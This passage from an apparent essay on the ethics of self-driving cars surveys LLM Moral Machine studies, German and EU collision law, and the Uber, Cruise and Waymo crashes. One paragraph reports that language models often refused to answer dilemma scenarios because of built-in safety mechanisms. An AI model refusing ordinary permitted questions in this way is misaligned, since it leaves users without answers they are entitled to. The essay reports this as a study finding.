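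The models may not have stable preferences to measure. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's first experiment with Llama 2, a small model from Meta. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. They also found that Takemoto's software had spread the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label would seem to favour certain characters. Takemoto's 2026 comparison gave every model the same prompt, so it did not test whether the labels affected the answers. A larger model may be less sensitive to labels, but the distance alone can't show whether it is.

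The persona given in a prompt also affects a model's answers. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Kim, Kwon and colleagues told three models to answer as particular kinds of people. Political views changed the models' answers more than any other trait, though they made little difference among human players. GPT-4o favoured high-status characters by default but reversed this preference when told to answer as a progressive person. The language of the prompt may matter less. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most did not agree strongly with people, but they did about as well in rare languages as in common ones.

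None of this shows how a driverless car would behave. The models read a sentence stating who will die, while a car has to work out from its sensors whether anyone is there. Ahmad and Takemoto add that a car must decide within milliseconds, which rules out the large models. They also say that the small models that are fast enough agree least with people. If a carmaker used such a model, an update could change the car's behaviour without anyone intending it. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and the next favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7).

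Closer agreement with the players is also a doubtful goal for a car. Germany's rules require cars to ignore age, sex, fitness and status, and most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the same. A model that ignored these four factors but matched people exactly on the other five would have a distance of about 0.6, no better than GPT-4's, and could reduce it only by discriminating by one or more of the four.

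*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which used scenarios like those in the 2015 surveys, found that language models often refused to answer at first because of built-in safety mechanisms. A chatbot can reasonably refuse, but a car that gets no answer from its software keeps moving towards whoever is in front of it.

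## Germany's 2017 ethics rules and the laws on unavoidable collisions

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. In June 2017, it rejected any choice between victims by age. More than a year later, Awad and colleagues reported that Moral Machine players strongly preferred to spare the young. The commission's twenty rules were recommendations, but parts of them later became binding, first in Germany and then across the European Union.

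### The commission and its rules on dilemmas

The commission first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the transport ministry, lists 14 members, including engineers, philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the heads of the motoring club ADAC and the federation of consumer organisations. Volkswagen's head of research and development and a member of Daimler's board also served. In early October 2016, the press reported that Daimler's Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the finished report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from Germany's academy of engineering.

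Most of the rules concern licensing, liability, data and the handover of control between car and driver. Four deal directly with dilemmas.

- Rule 5 tells makers to use every technical option to keep dilemmas from arising, including better brakes, warning signals and limits on where the cars may drive.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents an injury to a person.
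- Rule 8 holds that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 limits how a car may treat its possible victims when it cannot avoid a crash.

The commission knew that rule 7 could go wrong. A car that spares a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damage to the wrong piece of property might cut off a city's electricity. The commission adopted the rule anyway because cars could apply it with existing technology and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. The rule excludes a setting that Millar had allowed, which would let an animal lover's car hit a wall rather than a deer. The commission did give highly developed animals priority over simple property damage, as long as no person would be hurt.

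Rule 8 relies on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it is to blame. A driver acts unlawfully if she kills one person to save several, but a court may decide afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, that she was not to blame. The commission did not think that anyone could turn such judgments into general instructions written in advance.

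The commission illustrated the problem with a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children, and either way the decision would be hers. If a programmer decides beforehand, someone else has decided whether she lives, even if the decision is correct. The commission feared that the state might prescribe the "correct" sacrifice, which is close to what Millar called paternalism. However, rule 8 does not determine how the car should respond, even though it has to do something.

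### What rule 9 forbids and what it allows

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means justifying one person's death by the lives it saves. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Whether a car may ever steer towards one person to save five depends on how one reconciles the ban on offsetting with this allowance.

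The ban on offsetting comes from constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be using the innocent people on board merely as a means of saving others. The commission acknowledged that this position is controversial among lawyers and philosophers, but thought lawmakers should respect it.

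The commission argued that programming a car is different because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody can tell who those few will be. A program that minimises the number of victims could likewise be in the interest even of the people it later kills, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

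An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a car must hit either a group of five people or one person standing apart, and each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the six places. If the car tosses a coin, everyone has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. If it always hits the lone person, everyone's chance falls to 1 in 6, so all six have a reason to accept that rule before they know their places. But if one of them always walks alone, the rule raises her chance of dying in such a crash from 1 in 2 to certainty, while the others are safe.

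People's habits differ so much that hardly any rule could reduce everyone's risk equally. Vaccination does not reduce risk equally either, because some people are more exposed to a disease than others. A more realistic condition would be that everyone ends up safer than they are now. Cars that prevented most ordinary crashes could meet this condition even for someone who always walks alone, because preventing those crashes would lower her risk far more than a rare forced choice would raise it.

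The commission's argument also makes its ban on choosing by age harder to defend. Everyone who grows old was young first, so a rule of sparing the young would lower each person's risk early in life and raise it later. Someone who did not know at what age they would meet such a car might accept that, just as they might accept a rule that saves the larger group. To keep the ban, the commission has to appeal to something other than people's interests before the collision. The best candidate is equal respect, because ranking people by age gives some of them less weight than others, while counting them does not.

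The commission defended general programming but refused to infer from it that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. This distinction makes sense for people, since a legislator can adopt a policy without choosing anyone's death and a driver can act without any policy. It is harder to apply to a car, because if engineers program the car to minimise casualties, the code that carries out the general policy will also steer it towards the one person in such an emergency.

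The commission did not reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only issue is how many of them to save. A car whose brakes fail in front of a crowded crossing could be in this position, if every path it can take leads into the crowd. The commission thought it might be reasonable to demand the option that saves the most people, but recommended further study.

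The commission classed every killing by such a vehicle as a wrong, but it did not want manufacturers to be liable for every one. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. Lütge, a member of the commission, later wrote in *Ethical questions and issues identified in the field of autonomous driving* that cars should be allowed to balance risks responsibly, for instance by adjusting their position in the lane, but never on the basis of personal characteristics. He left open which objective features of road users the cars should consider instead.

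### People who did not create the risk

The last sentence of rule 9 forbids people who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not. This is close to the distinction that Hübner and White found in Foot's and Thomson's early papers. It also means that the car in Nyholm and Smids's truck example must stay off the pavement, even though killing the pedestrian would save its five passengers.

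Other cases are less clear because Rule 9 does not define who counts as involved. A cyclist creates some risk, though far less than a car does. A pedestrian who crosses on a red light may have caused the emergency, and a small child in the back seat did not choose to travel by car. The rule has only two categories, involved and not involved, so someone has to decide where the cyclist and the child belong. The Munich planner instead reduces the weight of a person's risk according to their share of responsibility.

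Millar's tunnel exposes a conflict with another part of the report. If the child who has fallen in the road is uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice the child to save its occupant, so it seems the car must hit the wall. But the BMVI report also denies that a car's user has a duty to die for others, and holds that protecting oneself is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people. The commission could avoid the conflict by reading "sacrifice" narrowly, so that a car sacrifices people only when it steers towards them. Braking in the lane would then be permissible even if the child died. That reading depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but Thomson had already pointed out that a motorist who takes her hands off the wheel still kills the people she runs over.

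### What became binding in Germany

The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The Bundestag passed the autonomous driving act on 20 May 2021, and the text went to the upper house, the Bundesrat, as *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The act covers driverless vehicles within approved operating areas.

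Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) covers unavoidable harm. It requires every driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions.

1. Its design must aim at avoiding and reducing harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, such as life or property, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority.
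3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give them any further weighting by personal characteristics.

The act turned rule 7 and the first part of rule 9 into law, but left out the ban on offsetting victims, the permission to reduce the number of injuries and the protection for uninvolved people. It also does not list the personal characteristics it refers to, though the commission's examples are an obvious guide.

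In June 2022, an ordinance called the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) added technical detail. The car must recognise other road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects, and predict how they will move. It must then weigh the risks to everything the law protects and brake or swerve accordingly. It must avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else.

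The ordinance also says that if a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not treat those people's protection as less important. This excludes the rule that the press attributed to Mercedes in 2016, and it would exclude the egoistic setting on Contissa and colleagues' knob. But no matching sentence prevents a maker from giving the people outside more weight. That leaves some room for Nyholm's proposal, in which the law sets a limit and people may choose to be more altruistic. A maker who offered such a setting would still have to meet the ordinance's general requirement to put everyone's safety first, including the occupants'.

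Neither text gives uninvolved people priority over the occupants. The ordinance mentions uninvolved people separately from other road users, as one might expect from rule 9, but gives both groups the same protection.

### The EU regulation

The EU adopted its own rules on 5 August 2022 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They govern type approval, the procedure in which an authority certifies a vehicle's design before the maker sells it. They apply to fully automated vehicles used within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or for parking without a driver. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

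In ordinary driving, the automated system must adapt to safety risks and give the protection of human life the highest priority. In an emergency, it must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. If it cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics. This rule is nearly a translation of the German act. Another clause forbids the system to subordinate human life outside the vehicle to human life inside, and is almost the same as the one in the German ordinance.

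The European Commission also included a provision, with no counterpart in section 1e, that the strategy for avoiding or softening a crash "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. The clauses on personal characteristics and on people outside the vehicle use the stronger "shall".

| | Ethics commission, 2017 | German act and ordinance | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
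| Life against property | life first | life first | life first |
| Personal features | no distinction | no weighting | no weighting |
| Number of victims | no offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | no rule beyond reducing harm | no rule beyond minimising risk |
| Occupants against people outside | no duty to sacrifice oneself, but no sacrificing the uninvolved | people outside must not come second | people outside must not come second |

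### A child and an adult

Suppose a child is in the car's lane, an adult is beside the lane, and the car must hit one of them. German and EU law forbid the car from using the child's age as a reason to steer towards the adult. Neither law determines which person it should hit, so it can choose on other grounds, such as the speed of the impact or the chance that each person gets out of the way. A car loses less speed when it swerves than when it brakes in a straight line, so a car that chooses the slower impact would stay in its lane and hit the child, or the adult if the two changed places.

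An inspector could test whether a car obeys the ban by running the same simulated crash twice, swapping only the positions of a child and an adult, and checking whether the manoeuvre changes. The test works even on a trained neural network whose decisions nobody can explain.

The test becomes harder to interpret if the child is more likely than the adult to die at the same speed. A planner that estimates injuries from body size would then spare the child without valuing the child's life more highly. Its designers could argue that they had predicted harm rather than weighted lives, and they could cite the EU provision on vulnerability. But the German commission listed physical constitution among the forbidden features, and the same kind of estimate would steer cars towards young men and away from women and old people. The safest reading is that a car may treat pedestrians as more vulnerable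 than people in cars but may not rank one pedestrian above another, which is how the Munich planner already works.

The ban applies only when the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life. Before that point, the car can and should take into account that a person is a child, because children are more likely to run into the road. The German ordinance requires cars to predict what people will do and to adapt their speed near schools. Slowing down for a child discriminates by age in a sense, but it does not sacrifice anyone else's life to protect the child.

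### One person and five

If five people are in the lane and one is beside it, neither ban applies, because being in the larger group is not a personal characteristic. The German act's aim of reducing harm seems to favour hitting the one. But the ordinance's duty to avoid collisions does not extend to a swerve that endangers somebody else. A lawyer could also argue that programming a car to kill the one violates the constitution, for the same reason that shooting down the airliner would have. German law therefore neither clearly requires nor clearly forbids the swerve. A cautious manufacturer would probably program the car to brake in the lane, since a court is less likely to see that as choosing a victim.

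The EU regulation requires the car to minimise risks, but it does not specify how to compare a risk to five people with a risk to one. Suppose braking in the lane gives each of the five a 10% chance of dying, and swerving gives the person at the side a 40% chance. Braking leads to 0.5 deaths on average and swerving to 0.4, so a planner that minimises expected deaths would swerve. A planner that minimises the highest individual risk would brake, because 10% is lower than 40%. The makers of both planners could claim to have followed the regulation.

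The answer also depends on where the five people are. If they are in the car and the one person is on the pavement, rule 9 of the commission's recommendations forbids the car to save them by sacrificing the pedestrian. The binding laws that followed protect the pedestrian less. They forbid the car to put its occupants first, but a car that gives every life equal weight and saves the larger group does not obviously break that rule.

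German law gives the authorities a way to find out what driverless cars do when a collision is unavoidable. The owner has to store data about crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect the data to monitor safety. It may also require makers to give it access to their software and algorithms. The ethics commission had asked in rule 8 for an independent public agency to learn from such cases. The authority does part of that job, but it also approves the cars, so it may have to investigate designs it accepted itself.

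### Other governments

The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), describes Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving. Some other governments considered the dilemmas but did not adopt a rule about victims.

In September 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued voluntary guidance that asked developers of automated cars to report on 15 topics, including ethical considerations. The agency recognised that protecting one car's occupants might endanger another's. It wanted developers to write their rules for such conflicts openly, with advice from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The version that replaced the guidance a year later had 12 topics and left out ethics.

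In 2020, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission took a different approach. The group, chaired by Bonnefon, who had helped create the Moral Machine, doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The experts thought the car's behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary driving, provided that this improved safety and reduced inequalities between kinds of road user. On this view, regulators should examine how much room a fleet gives cyclists before they ask whom a car would hit. The group's recommendations were not binding.

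The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make the roads safer and authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act itself contains no rule for choosing between victims. Its standard is close to the Stanford proposal to give driverless cars the duties that drivers already have. Both are weak in the same way, because there is no settled view of what a careful driver does when she must hit either one person or five.

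The United Nations rules that mattered most to Germany's lawmakers concerned control of the vehicle. In 2021 the government had to show that driverless cars were compatible with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), relied on a UN working group's 2018 recommendations, which the government read as allowing such cars if a person inside or outside the car can switch off the automated driving. The German act therefore requires a human technical supervisor for every vehicle. The supervisor does not watch the car constantly and could hardly intervene in the half-second before a crash, so this safeguard is of little help in the unavoidable collisions that rule 9 covers.

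### The rules in 2026

The German ordinance, as amended in May 2026, still requires cars to follow the three conditions in section 1e. By then, businesses were asking for other changes. In February, the digital industry association Bitkom published *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), which called for EU-wide operating permits and a simpler way to extend an approved area to neighbouring streets. Bitkom also wanted to let a company, not only a named person, act as technical supervisor.

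The EU amended its regulation in March 2026 but did not change the provisions on unavoidable risks to life. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), prepares for unlimited sales of self-parking cars. Under the scheme in place since 2022, makers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year.

The European Commission set a stricter standard for these parking systems than for driving on the road. The systems must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path, including someone who cuts in or crosses in front of the car. The maker has to choose a top speed that suits the car park, up to 30 km/h. With the brakes and half-second delay assumed earlier, a car needs about 8.5 m to stop from 30 km/h but less than 2 m from 10 km/h. In a narrow car park where pillars hide people from view, a maker can meet the standard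 only by making the car drive slowly.

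## The Tempe death and later robotaxi crashes: what went wrong on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, nine months after the German commission presented its rules, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had one person ahead of it and more than five seconds to stop, so it did not have to choose between victims.

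### What the software made of Elaine Herzberg

The car was doing 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 107 m away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 28 m to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her instead of braking.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
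|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
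| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. It also had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer round her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far across the road for that to work.

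By then only hard braking could help, and two of Uber's rules prevented it. The first suppressed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency, in case it was a false alarm or the safety driver took over. Under the other rule, the car would then brake as hard as Uber permitted, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

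Judging by the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when its software recognised the emergency. If the brakes had responded without delay, full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which by the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph. Engineers normally use such limits to keep a ride smooth, so a comfort setting affected how badly the car could hurt someone.

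### Who made the choices in Tempe

Uber introduced the one-second pause because false alarms could have made its cars manoeuvre violently. That is a real danger. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents the company recorded over the previous eighteen months, though the NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms. The pause protected people in and behind the car but put anyone in front of it at greater risk. Goodall and Himmelreich wanted people to examine this kind of decision about risk, and Uber's engineers made it long before the crash that killed Herzberg.

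The rule against braking merely to soften a crash is much harder to defend. When the pause ended and the hazard remained, a slower impact would have been better for Herzberg on any moral theory. Such a design would also violate Germany's 2021 act, which imposes a duty to reduce harm.

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators to watch for them. The company relied on its operators to make up for a gap in its software, then made their job harder in autumn 2017 by cutting each car's crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

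WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* identifies the operator that night as Rafaela Vasquez. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

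The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre staged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

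The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Herzberg's share of the fault might matter to a planner that gives less weight to harm to people who are partly at fault, like the Munich one, but the car still should have braked.

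### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, knocking her into the next lane, and later fled. An empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran over her at about 19 mph and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

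A report that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and gave to California's utilities regulator included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car was supposed to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't recognize this because of an error in its map.

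Pulling over is usually sensible because a stopped car blocks traffic, and the city had complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic. But the rule let the car move before anyone had checked where the woman was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

Exponent's calculations suggest that the car could have avoided its first impact with her if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, although Exponent's summary says that this impact "may not have been avoidable" even then. The car could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, so a computer that treated that collision as a warning would have had about two seconds to start braking. The car began to brake only a quarter of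 a second before it hit her. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people take longer to react.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the robotaxi had sped up by 8 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. It had no rule for a danger to someone else that might become a hazard for the robotaxi a moment later.

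By the following morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with officials that day, the company played or tried to play a video of the whole crash, often over a poor connection, and left them to notice the dragging themselves. The law firm that investigated Cruise's response found no proof that the company meant to deceive anyone, though it did not interview the officials. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

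### Waymo's crashes in 2026

Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States and provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reported that the child had come out from behind a parked car and suffered minor injuries, and that the robotaxi had slowed sharply before the impact. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause. If that account is right, the main question is how fast a car should pass parked cars outside a school, because the child was still hidden a second or two before the impact.

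Several other crashes that year began, like Cruise's, with a human driver. In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and sent the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped, according to the company's report to the road safety agency NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Because the Waymo was stationary, no ethics setting could have made any difference to the cyclist. In Los Angeles the same month, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In August, a car in Dallas threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

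Waymo's cars have also had trouble with school buses, though not in the way Marcus imagined. They have repeatedly driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and in Austin one did so while a pupil was crossing. Everyone in the trolley debate would agree that the car should stop in this situation. Waymo changed its software in late 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the violations came after the company said the fix was complete, and opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March.

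### How often Waymo's cars crash

In a 2025 paper, Waymo's own researchers compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a safety driver, up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo's staff also produced the human estimates, which leaves room for favourable assumptions, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count. The distance is too short to compare deaths, since human drivers in the United States cover roughly 80 million miles for each person killed. It is also far below the 300 million miles Smith calculated for fatal crashes. The figures predate the crashes of 2026.

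The breakdown by type of road user matters because a fleet could have a low overall crash rate and still protect its passengers by endangering cyclists. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are much safer for people outside them.

### Has a driverless car had to choose whom to hit?

The public accounts of these crashes do not describe a car that could save one person only by hitting another. A crash on a California freeway in October 2026 came closer. A Tesla was travelling at about 70 mph in the dark when a 71-year-old man walked into its path. Video shows the car braking and veering left, but its right front corner hit and killed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The Tesla was not a robotaxi. The man in the driver's seat told police that its self-driving mode was on, but the police have not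 said whether he or the software braked and steered. The article does not mention anyone in the space to the left, where the car veered.

Even so, the crash shows how a forced choice could arise at freeway speeds, where a car that can no longer stop in time can often still swerve. If a motorcyclist had been in the next lane, the Tesla or its driver would have faced a choice close to the one in Smith's case of the two trucks. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from driving on freeways without a human driver because its cars had entered closed work zones. The ban also happens to keep its driverless cars off the roads where such choices are most likely.

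Another incident in Uber's test records comes close to a trolley case. An oncoming vehicle entered a test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. If a pedestrian had been where the parked car was, the incident would have matched Nyholm and Smids's truck example. In the actual incident, a human made the choice and only property was at stake.

A real dilemma could also go unnoticed, because crash reports describe what a car hit but seldom the other paths its software rejected. Exponent had access to Cruise's planning data, but much of the section on how the planner works is blacked out in the published version of its analysis. The near-crash data that German law requires owners to store would be a better place to look.

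### The claim that a well-designed car never gets there

Many engineers think the trolley problem is the wrong question to ask about driverless cars. David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers discuss it but engineers do not, because a driverless car must never get into such a situation. He says its makers design it to avoid one and that, unlike people, it does not react too late. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his remarks with some scepticism and adds that Volvo's self-driving division takes a similar view.

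This is a sound design goal, and it matches the German commission's rule 5. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes both support it, since earlier braking would have done more good in each case than any rule for ranking victims. It is much weaker as a prediction about real cars, because Uber's car and Cruise's both reacted late. Twohig could reply that they were badly designed, but if every late reaction counts as proof of bad design, no crash could disprove the prediction.

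The crashes that began with other drivers are a stronger objection. If the woman in San Francisco had landed in front of the Cruise car half a second later, no braking after that point could have prevented the impact. A cautious car can keep more distance from hazards, but a crash can still throw a person or a vehicle into its path. Twohig can fairly say that a dilemma also requires a person in the only escape route, and that engineers save more lives by preventing the first emergency than by planning for the two together.

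### ReactBench-AD

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well some of the newest driving software handles a sudden hazard. The researchers took thousands of real driving scenes and edited a pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images, at the point the vehicle carrying the camera would reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later if it carried on as before. They then compared the path each model planned with and without the object. The six models were research systems, four built on language models that can interpret images and two on video generators, and none is known to drive a robotaxi.

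With half a second's warning, braking could not have prevented 22% to 28% of the collisions. With a second or more, there were no collisions of this kind. A simple calculation explains the jump. A hazard that a car will reach in τ seconds at speed v is v × τ away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² needs v²/16 to stop, so it can stop in time only if

v ≤ 16 × τ

With half a second's warning, a car can stop in time from speeds up to 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. With a full second, the limit is 58 km/h, and no car in the test was going faster than 40 km/h. These limits apply only if the brakes work instantly. If they take half a second, as in the earlier stopping-distance examples, no car can stop in time with half a second's warning, and with one second only those below 29 km/h can. Twohig's claim therefore depends on at least a second or so of warning at city speeds, which better software cannot always provide.

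The models did badly even when they had plenty of time to react. In the best result, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 still planned a collision in 62% of cases. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. When there was a pedestrian, it nearly always wrote that it should slow down or stop, but then usually planned a path that did not slow the car enough. In Tempe, too, the car detected something in the road but did not brake for it.

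Theodoridis and colleagues then gave one of the models, ReCogDrive, a short course of extra training on edited scenes. Before this training, the share of its plans that were safe was only 0.5 percentage points higher than if it had ignored the hazard. Afterwards, it was 41.4 points higher. The model's score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0, so the trade-off that Basl and Behrends had warned about barely appeared. The opposite trade-off had appeared in earlier rounds of training, which raised ReCogDrive's score for ordinary driving but made it less likely to avoid a stationary car. These results come from single four-second plans, with no car actually moving, so they do not show how the models would perform over several rounds of planning.

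To train the model, the researchers had to specify the right response to each hazard. They trained it to stay on its original path and brake, stopping a metre short if possible. When braking could not prevent a collision, they still had it brake at the full 8 m/s², the opposite of the rule Uber's car was following when it hit Elaine Herzberg.

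## How far the puzzle dominated anthologies and journals, and why

Several writers say that the choice of victim came to dominate the ethics of driverless cars, though neither Uber's car nor Cruise's had to make that choice. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, wrote that trolley-style questions "have dominated recent discussion" and thought the interest misplaced. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the same complaint about public and academic debate. Cunneen, Mullins and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)*, wanted to move the discussion on to more pressing matters. The contents pages of the main anthologies, however, suggest that the puzzle did not dominate robot ethics from the start.

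### Counting chapters

The table sorts the chapters of five books by their titles and by the headings of the parts they appear in.

| Book | Chapters | On cars | On trolley cases | On military robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robot Ethics* (2011) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *Machine Ethics* (2011) | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (essays from 1992 to 2014) | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017) | 24 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
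| *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2022) | 26 | 26 | 8 | 0 |

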